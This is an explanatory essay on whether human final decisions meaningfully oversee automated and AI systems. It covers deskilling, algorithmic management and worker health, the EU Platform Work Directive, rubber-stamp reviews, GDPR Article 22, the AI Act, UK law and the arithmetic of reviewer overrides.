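In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and similar settings, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation weakens the skills of the people who supervise it. Engineers automate a process partly because people are unreliable, then leave a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who only watch gradually lose the skills they need to take over, and the more reliable the machine, the less practice they get. Taking over also requires more skill than normal running, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors won't have.

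A rule that people must make the final decision could weaken in the same way. Suppose a benefits office requires a caseworker to decide every refusal, but software assesses each claim first. The first caseworkers have assessed thousands of claims themselves and can recognise a bad recommendation. Twenty years later, most of them have retired, and their successors have only read the software's assessments. A person still makes every decision, but may no longer know enough to overrule the software for good reason.

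If caseworkers start following the software's recommendations more often, the software may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped noticing its mistakes. The office would have to test the caseworkers to find out which.

The American College of Physicians, a professional body for specialists in internal medicine, raised this concern in a position paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in September 2026. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the college considers deskilling an ethical issue because patients suffer when a system makes an error that their doctor can no longer catch. The college wants autonomous AI to be rare and limited to simple, low-risk decisions. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) adds that the college is especially worried about trainees and less experienced doctors. The colonoscopy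 studies offer little support for the idea that these groups are at greater risk, since the Polish study included only experienced doctors and the less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no loss of skill.

Others use deskilling as an argument against human oversight. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that doctors may make results worse when they supervise an AI system that outperforms them, partly because of deskilling. One co-author runs an AI health company, and another has investments in that company and in OpenAI. Both papers imply that a doctor who has lost the relevant skill is a poor safeguard. The skill is worth preserving only if a practised doctor would catch enough of the errors that the AI system still makes.

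### Ways to preserve skills

Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". One common proposal is regular practice without AI, which Bainbridge also recommended for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule this practice during routine work or in simulations. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it would work, because the doctors already worked without AI in nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period. If their skills really declined, frequent days without AI did not prevent it. Longer breaks from AI might work better, as might practice in which doctors learn what they missed.

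To prevent never-skilling, some medical schools have considered banning AI in the first years of training, according to Rodman. A ban would ensure that students practised the basic skills at least once, but they could still lose them later.

Another proposal is for doctors to decide before seeing the AI system's output. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) quotes a doctor who adopted this rule after realising that he had not thought about a single patient independently that day. The rule keeps doctors practising daily and gives them an opinion to compare with the system's. The experiments with hints and tutoring offer some indirect support, since people did better when they kept doing part of the work. But deciding first takes time, which the hospital may have bought the system to save, and the rule doesn't suit tools that mark the screen during an examination.

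Skill tests would at least reveal a loss. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. Ordinary records would rarely be enough to detect a decline in a single doctor. A hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unassisted colonoscopies from before AI was introduced, and as many from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A test using recorded examinations in which the locations of the growths are already known would need far fewer cases because every doctor would review the same ones. A benefits office could similarly test caseworkers on old claims with known errors, without showing them the software's recommendation.

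## Workers' health under automated management

A caseworker who decides benefit claims with the help of software may also work under software that chooses her next claim and counts how many she closes in an hour. This is called algorithmic management. It first became common in taxi and delivery apps and has spread to warehouses, shops and hospitals. The software does not have to use AI, since a simple timer can set the pace of work as strictly as a machine-learning model.

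Surveys link algorithmic management to stress, pain and accidents. In the largest recent survey, the links are weak, and surveys of this kind can't show that the software caused the problems. The European Union has nevertheless passed a law that protects platform workers' health and requires a person to make the most serious decisions about those workers.

### How software could make workers ill

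Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026) apply three established models of work stress that predate algorithmic management in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, an editorial based on a review of 39 studies. In the demand–control–support model, work is most stressful when demands are high and the worker has little control and little help. In the effort–reward imbalance model, people suffer when they put in more than they get back in pay, respect or security. The job demands–resources model is broader, and predicts burnout when demands exceed whatever helps a person cope, such as autonomy or friendly colleagues.

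A courier whose app sets the order of his stops and allows 12 minutes for each delivery faces high demands and has little control over his work. He may also ride dangerously to keep up. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a study of food delivery riders, describes tight delivery windows as a cause of risky riding and injuries.

Surveillance can be stressful even when the pace of work is reasonable, because people worry about how others will judge them. In *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research linking surveillance at work to more stress and poorer well-being.

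Unpredictable income affects the balance of effort and reward. Workers paid per delivery tend to have worse health than those on a salary, perhaps because they lose money whenever they rest. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they couldn't afford one. Pay that low would harm them whether software or a manager set it.

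Security is part of the reward for work, and fear of dismissal takes it away. That fear can also put workers in physical danger. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Workers also have a reason to work while sick if absence reduces their access to shifts. In 2020 an Italian court ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access in this way, even when they missed work because of illness.

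### What the surveys found

Müller and colleagues analysed telephone interviews conducted in spring 2022 with 27,242 workers in 29 European countries. The workers were sampled at random, so the survey did not depend on people volunteering because they had a complaint. Interviewers asked whether employers used digital devices to monitor workers, allocate tasks or shifts automatically, or have third parties rate performance. About 53% of workers reported at least one of these functions, and 8% reported all three. The questions were broad, so a worker whose manager checks timesheets on a laptop might have answered yes.

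In 2024, Hennum Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues asked 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse workers more detailed questions for *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (2025). They recruited volunteers through social media advertisements and union newsletters, so workers who blamed software for their poor health may have been more eager to take part.

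The table shows results adjusted for age, education and other differences. The odds in the first results column are the number of people with a problem divided by the number without it.

| Problem | Müller and colleagues: change in odds for each added function | Hennum Nilsson and colleagues: how common with high exposure, compared with little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, depression or anxiety; distress in the Swedish study | +6% | 2.12 times |
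| Muscle or joint pain | +8% | 1.54 times |
| Headaches or eyestrain | +11% | 1.68 times |
| Accidents or injuries | +7% | 1.92 times |
| Fatigue | +6% | Not measured |
| Poor sleep | Not measured | 1.30 times (not significant) |

The European effects are small. If 25 of every 100 workers with none of the three functions reported stress, depression or anxiety, about 28 of every 100 with all three would. Adding one ordinary source of stress, such as time pressure or bullying, would raise the figure from 25 to about 38.

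However, Müller and colleagues adjusted for time pressure and lack of autonomy, two of the main ways software could harm people. If an app makes a courier ill by rushing him, their analysis attributes the harm to time pressure rather than to the app. Without the adjustment, they might have blamed software for stress caused by the kinds of jobs where employers use it. A single survey can't show which analysis is more accurate.

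The Swedish estimates are much larger, perhaps because of who volunteered, or because software controls logistics work more tightly than most jobs. They are also imprecise, since only 84 people had high exposure. The true ratio for accidents could plausibly be anywhere from 1.22 to 3.01.

Some results show no clear harm. Among the Swedish warehouse workers, algorithmic management had no significant link with pain, headaches or poor sleep. In the European survey, monitoring was associated with all five health problems, but automatic task allocation had no significant link with stress, fatigue or accidents. When Müller and colleagues allowed the link with accidents to vary between countries, it was significant only in Greece and Sweden. The Greek result could be due to chance, given the number of countries tested, but the Swedish one is probably too strong for that.

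Bowdler and colleagues cite a larger effect from another analysis of the same European survey, in which health problems rose by 16.5% with each step up in algorithmic management. They also cite a survey of 5,141 Nordic workers that found nearly twice as much stress in workplaces that used algorithmic management intensively. Like the other two surveys, these collected data at only one point in time.

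Even repeated surveys leave some doubt about whether automated management makes workers unhappy. *Algorithmic management and gig workers' workplace wellbeing* surveyed food delivery workers twice, and acknowledges that unhappy workers may come to see the software more negatively.

There is less evidence of benefits. *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being* reports that most research finds control by software reduces well-being, but cites a finding that it can improve well-being by making work seem fairer. This is plausible, since a human dispatcher might give the best jobs to friends. Many platform workers can also choose their hours, though prices and ratings may push them to work at particular times. Bowdler and colleagues consider the evidence of benefits limited and largely theoretical. They report that workers' job satisfaction falls less when employers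 explain how the software makes decisions, and less still when employers involve workers in introducing it.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work that customers request through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms.

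Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, and any other decision that would be equally damaging. Software may still recommend these decisions. Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions that software makes or supports affect workers.

Article 12 of the directive requires platforms to assess the risks that their automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, including accidents, physical strain and psychological harm, and to take measures to prevent them. Platforms may not use these systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their physical or mental health. The directive doesn't define undue pressure. A deadline that a courier can meet only by speeding seems to qualify, but national authorities and courts will have to decide less obvious cases.

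The requirement for a human decision protects everyone who does platform work, including the self-employed, but the health rules protect only those with an employment relationship. The directive makes that relationship easier to establish by presuming it exists when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed.

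These rules do not match the health evidence very well. Most workers in the European survey had ordinary jobs, and the Swedish study excluded platform workers, so the figures in the table mainly describe people the directive doesn't cover. The requirement for a human decision addresses only the fear of dismissal. Monitoring has the most consistent link with poor health, and a platform may monitor a driver all day without any decision being made. If the directive improves health, the ban on undue pressure will probably contribute more than the requirement for a human decision.

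Neither survey shows whether workers are healthier when a person decides on dismissals. Müller and colleagues had no data on automated dismissal, and the Swedish researchers combined their question about it with others in a single score.

### One driver's suspension

Suppose Lucia drives for a taxi app in Slovakia, and that Slovak law follows the wording of the directive. A closed bridge forces her to take a longer route on three trips, and the app's software flags them as detours meant to inflate the fare. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems used to suspend some drivers automatically on this kind of suspicion. Under the directive, the software may send the flag to a staff member but may not block Lucia's account, even for an hour.

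On Tuesday morning, a staff member looks at the three routes on a map. He doesn't know about the bridge, so he suspends Lucia. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person she can discuss the facts with. It doesn't have to ask for her side of the story before suspending her.

On Friday, Lucia requests a review and attaches a notice of the bridge closure. The platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must also correct it within two weeks of the original decision. Read literally, this rule requires the platform to restore her account by a Tuesday, three days before its reply is due.

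The directive doesn't require a different person to carry out the review, and it doesn't let Lucia keep driving while she waits. If she normally earns €600 a week through the app, a two-week suspension costs her €1,200. She may be able to claim compensation, but her rent could fall due first. The human decision would have prevented this only if the staff member had checked for road closures or called her.

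Lucia can request this review only if she doesn't count as a "business user" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. Disputes about that term could affect some self-employed drivers.

### The countries that met the deadline

EU member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed the same countries except Lithuania. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the directive, and Cyprus and Malta already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

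Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had urged the government to produce one. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat also suggested making food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly instead of through subcontractors. A directive is addressed to governments, so a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private platform until Germany passes a law. The courier can still rely on general data protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions.

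On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss such deadlines, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a different directive.

### Objections about fraud, speed and cost

Uber made several of the arguments for automated suspension in its defence in a data protection case. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it almost €825 million over automated decisions it made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber has stopped the violations and appealed.

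Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, but even a brief suspension can matter to someone who lives from week to week. Uber also said that people reviewed cases before any permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority found that software had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings, which Uber denies. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, stressed that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next".

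An automatic block stops a dishonest driver sooner than a human decision would. If a driver overcharges by €5 on two trips an hour, waiting six hours for a person to decide costs passengers €60, which the platform could refund. Waiting is much more dangerous if the driver appears to be drunk. The directive makes no exception for emergencies, so a platform would need staff on duty at all hours to act on such reports quickly.

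Automatic blocks also affect innocent people. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, but they suggest that acting faster on every flag would also punish more honest drivers.

The cost of having people make the decisions depends on how many there are. Uber argued that the fine was disproportionate partly because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Spending half a day on each of those cases would take 63 working days a year, which a company of Uber's size could easily afford. Temporary suspensions for suspected fraud may be far more numerous, and their number would largely determine the cost.

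Unions want governments to do more for platform workers. In October, 14 Greek delivery unions asked for stronger protections (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*). Unions have also warned that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The directive forbids governments from using it as grounds for reducing workers' existing protection.

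A platform could reduce cost and delay by having one employee approve hundreds of flags an hour. The directive requires the people who oversee automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to override them. But it requires only that "a human being" make the decision to suspend someone, and it sets no minimum time for considering the case.

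## What counts as a human final decision

An employee who approves hundreds of driver suspensions an hour is making human final decisions, because no suspension takes effect without the employee's approval. The drivers may gain nothing from this. Judging a rule that reserves decisions for people requires knowing when a person becomes involved and whether that person could realistically change the outcome.

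### One benefit claim under five arrangements

Suppose Daniel, who lives in Dublin, loses his job and applies for a means-tested benefit. The benefits office's software checks his bank records, finds a €3,000 payment that he did not declare as income, and outputs "refuse". The payment came from his insurer after a burst pipe ruined his kitchen, so it isn't income and a refusal would be a mistake.

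With no human involved, the software rejects the claim on Monday morning and sends Daniel a letter. Nobody at the office knows his claim exists. If he submits another claim, the software will find the same payment and reject it again.

If a human decides only on appeal, the refusal still takes effect on Monday, but Daniel can ask a caseworker to reconsider it. He sends her the insurer's letter, and five weeks later she awards the benefit. She can find the mistake easily because Daniel has told her where it is. But she reviews only the refusals that people challenge. If the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 200 of them appeal and win, the other 800 don't get the benefit.

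With human monitoring, a supervisor watches the software at work and can stop it. The software decides 2,000 claims a day, so she sees totals rather than individual files. If refusals doubled overnight because a bank had changed the format of its statements, she would probably notice and halt the system, but she would not notice Daniel's claim. Staying alert is also hard when nothing goes wrong for weeks. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this case.

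When a person must approve each case, the software only recommends a refusal, and nothing happens until a caseworker accepts or rejects it. Her screen shows "undeclared income: €3,000". She may phone Daniel to ask about it, or click "accept" and open the next claim.

When the human decides first, the caseworker reads the claim and records her decision before she sees the software's. She might ask Daniel about the payment. If she misses it, the software's output gives her a reason to look again. Some doctors work this way to keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes the most staff time.

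| Arrangement | Daniel's claim if no person acts | Human final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| No human | Refused | No |
| Human on appeal | Refused | No |
| Human monitoring with power to stop | Refused | No |
| Human approval of each case | Undecided | Yes |
| Human decision before seeing the software's view | Undecided | Yes |

A simple way to classify a real system is to ask what would happen if all the staff were off sick for a day. The decisions are automated if refusals would still go out, however many people normally monitor the system, and people make the final decisions if claims would pile up. The delay would also do harm, since Daniel has no money while he waits.

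More human control does not always protect the claimant better. A caseworker who spends an hour on Daniel's appeal will help him more than one who approves his refusal in two seconds. Offices can also combine arrangements, for example by letting software award benefits on its own but sending every recommended refusal to a caseworker. Staff could then spend their time on the decisions most likely to hurt someone.

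### The conditions for meaningful review

A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and does not suffer for disagreeing with the machine. The EDPS paper uses a similar list from Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds that employers have to provide the necessary time, training and working conditions.

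Its examples show how each condition can fail. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the algorithm was used. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges consult a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many had the authority to decide but reportedly lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores competently.

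Useful information is hard to provide because explanations can mislead. In an experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation. Daniel's caseworker would learn little from a message that "income" was the main factor in his refusal. She needs to see the bank record that shows the insurer's name.

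The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. A person can confirm in a second that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

Employers can discourage staff from disagreeing with software, either openly or through targets. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, so an employee who checked each notice carefully would have fallen behind.

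One missing condition can make the others useless. Suppose Daniel's caseworker has good training, the full file and an hour to read it, but must write a two-page justification whenever she overrules the software. When she is busy, she may accept the refusal to avoid writing the justification, even if she sees that the payment came from an insurer.

Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions may not want to help the person affected. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is why Sterz and colleagues include intentions, though an employer can check a reviewer's training much more easily than their motives.

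The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, so meaningful oversight helps by definition. Defining it instead as review by people with enough authority, competence, information and time doesn't settle whether those reviewers catch more mistakes than they make.

### Doctors who refused claims in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna would cover the treatment. If it wasn't, the software passed the claim to a doctor, who could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

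At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work by about 75 people.

The refusals were human final decisions, since none took effect without a doctor's signature. The doctors had the authority, and presumably the competence, to decide otherwise. But they did not have the patient's file in front of them or the time to read it, so the review was not meaningful.

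Cigna said the tool did not use AI, helped the company pay routine claims faster, and did not deny anyone care because patients had already been treated. Whether the tool used AI does not affect whether a doctor reviewed the claim. A refusal after treatment could still leave patients with the bill.

A better defence would be that people had decided in advance which diagnoses justified which treatments, so human judgement went into every refusal. That is a reasonable way to handle routine cases, but it amounts to an automated decision under a rule that people wrote, and a patient whose case doesn't fit the rule depends on a good appeal. The signature may make patients less likely to appeal, if they assume a doctor has studied their case.

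A later California law, in force since January 2025, would make such refusals much harder to defend. It forbids insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history, their individual circumstances and their own clinician's recommendation. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so insurers can still use software to speed those up.

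The law's main strength is its list of what the reviewer must consider, since nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time. An insurer could summarize the history on one screen, add a box marked "reviewed", and expect its doctors to finish in 20 seconds. An inspector who looked only at the boxes would find nothing wrong. Records of how long each doctor spent on each case would be more useful.

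### When a score is the decision

Sometimes the person who signs off on a decision works for a different organisation from the one that runs the software. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it didn't make decisions, because its customers decided whether to lend.

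In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case, C-634/21, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection for people in her position. The lender would have had to explain the decision without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no duty to explain the score as a decision.

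The judgment makes it harder to avoid the law by calling a decision a "score" or a "recommendation". The EDPS reports that police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the rating. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". When staff rely heavily on a system, the EDPS recommends that their employer oversee it as though it made the decisions alone.

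The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly", and the rate of agreement can't settle the question. If Daniel's office refuses 95 of every 100 claims that the software recommends refusing, the caseworkers may have checked all 100 and found five mistakes, or they may have checked only five. The office would have to test the caseworkers to find out, as it would to detect lost skills.

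### Article 22 and the plan to loosen it

The SCHUFA case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person give their view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

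Article 22 therefore requires human involvement before a decision by default, but when an exception applies, human review on appeal is often enough. Daniel has no contract with the benefits office, so the office could automate his refusal only if he explicitly consented or a law allowed it.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process, as the law firm Shoosmiths points out in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils. To prevent abuse of this, official guidelines on the GDPR say that the person's involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An Austrian court has looked at practical signs of such involvement, including whether advisers were trained to make independent assessments, kept records and discussed the results with the people affected.

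An office could put all of this in its staff manual and still give caseworkers 20 seconds for each claim. If a court accepted a 20-second review as human involvement, Daniel could be worse off than if no one had reviewed his claim, because he would lose the right under Article 22 to obtain human intervention or contest the decision. He might still have a right of appeal under benefits law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and AI. The proposed wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), replaces the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that organisations may make such decisions "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that this turns a prohibition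 with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two are logically equivalent, since both allow automated decisions only when an exception applies, but the new wording could still influence how courts treat doubtful cases.

The other, more important change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". At present, an online lender that could easily employ loan officers may struggle to show that it needs to automate its refusals. Under the proposal, being able to employ them would not count against it. EDRi fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

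In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) calls this the Commission's most useful clarification of the article. There is a good argument for it, because a person could make almost any decision given enough time and money, so a strict reading of "necessary" would mean the contract exception covered almost nothing. But the proposed reading hardly limits the exception. Under the draft's explanatory notes, companies should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but they don't have to compare those systems with a human decision.

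The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of the plan. According to Barczentewicz, their May 2026 draft restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the statement about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), includes that recital.

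The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The last-minute changes reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) concerned trade secrets and small companies, so the compromise on Article 22 has probably survived. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. Parliament and the member states must then negotiate a final text, and the current Article 22 applies until that text takes effect.

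### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, along with many used in hiring and credit. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

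Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each case. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a benefits system, it could be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to stop it, so Daniel's refusal could go out before anyone had seen it. The only legal obstacle would then be Article 22 of the GDPR.

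Nominal compliance would be easy. The developer could supply a stop button, a training video and a warning about automation bias, and the benefits office could appoint one trained supervisor to watch 2,000 decisions a day. A court might find that this was not "effective" oversight, but neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee.

These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit. For AI covered by existing product safety laws, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Daniel's office could therefore install a system now and use it for more than three years before Article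 14 applied. A private lender that bought one in November 2027 might never have to comply if it made no substantial changes.

### Britain's move towards review on request

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it, and the main changes took effect in February 2026. As Shoosmiths explains, the old Article 22 restrictions now cover only decisions that use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. With other data, organisations may let software decide alone on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. They must still explain the decision, hear the person's side, and provide human intervention on request.

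If Daniel lived in Liverpool and the software used only his bank records, data protection law would allow the office to refuse him automatically and wait for him to complain. If he claimed a disability benefit, the software would probably use health data, and the stricter rules would apply.

Shoosmiths notes that organisations now have less reason to add a person just to avoid the prohibition. This could make them more open about automation. An office that admits its refusals are automated has to tell Daniel so, and he then knows he can ask for a person to review his case. But claimants have to request the review themselves, often when they are ill or short of money, and those who don't ask won't get one.

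Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When organisations assess this, they must consider, among other things, how far profiling contributed to the decision. The government can also specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful. It could use this power to speed up benefit decisions by declaring a quick approval meaningful, regardless of how much the caseworker had read.

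The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, set a more demanding standard in its guidance on AI, which predates the act. It advises that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. An office could ignore that advice and answer Daniel's request for human intervention by having a caseworker run his claim through the software again and confirm the result. That would count as his review even if she had never opened the insurer's letter.

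## Whether human final decisions reduce errors

Letting people make the final decision doesn't necessarily reduce errors, because a reviewer who corrects some of a machine's mistakes may also overturn some of its correct answers. A common argument for human final decisions is that people can spot a machine's errors and stop them from taking effect. People do spot some of these errors, but that alone doesn't show that the total number of errors falls.

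In experiments, people usually do better with AI than without it. But when the AI system is more accurate than they are, letting them make the final decision tends to produce worse results than using the system alone.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to award a benefit. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the software is right. A reviewer overrides a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. The final decision is right if the software was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the software was wrong and the reviewer overrode it:

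final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

If an AI system's accuracy without a human reviewer is *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors but changes a share *f* of its correct decisions to wrong ones, then overrides add (1 − *a*)*h* to accuracy and subtract *af*. They therefore improve accuracy only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose the software at a benefits office is right about 900 of every 1,000 claims, and a caseworker catches half of its 100 errors. If she also overrides 5% of the right outputs, she corrects 50 decisions and introduces 45 new errors, so accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%. If she overrides 10% of the right outputs, she introduces 90 new errors, and accuracy falls to 86%. She catches 50 errors in both cases, so counting them would not show whether she was improving accuracy.

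The better the software, the more selective she has to be.

| Software's accuracy | How many times as likely she must be to override a wrong output as a right one | Share of right outputs she can override before doing net harm, if she catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

If software is right 99% of the time, a caseworker who overrode 5% of its correct outputs would reduce accuracy to about 94.6%. Even if she caught every error, she would still lower accuracy if she overrode more than about one in 99 correct outputs.

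### Doctors' overrides in practice

Few studies report enough detail to calculate these rates for real experts. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, along with the medical texts it cited, and could change their own answer.

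The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but this was still about five percentage points below CORA's. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases in which CORA was wrong (34%), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 in which it was right (10%). The first rate is about three times the second. It needed to be seven times the second for the physicians to match CORA's accuracy, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

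The questions were exam-style, so the physicians could not ask about symptoms or order a test, as they could with a real patient. But they committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, which should have protected their independence. They still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA wrong.

CORA's citations may have led some physicians to give up correct answers. When physicians thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the citations. Developers often add sources so that users can check answers, but here the sources seem to have made some errors more convincing.

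### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias reduces the share of errors that reviewers catch. They may accept a wrong recommendation, or overlook something because the machine did not flag it.

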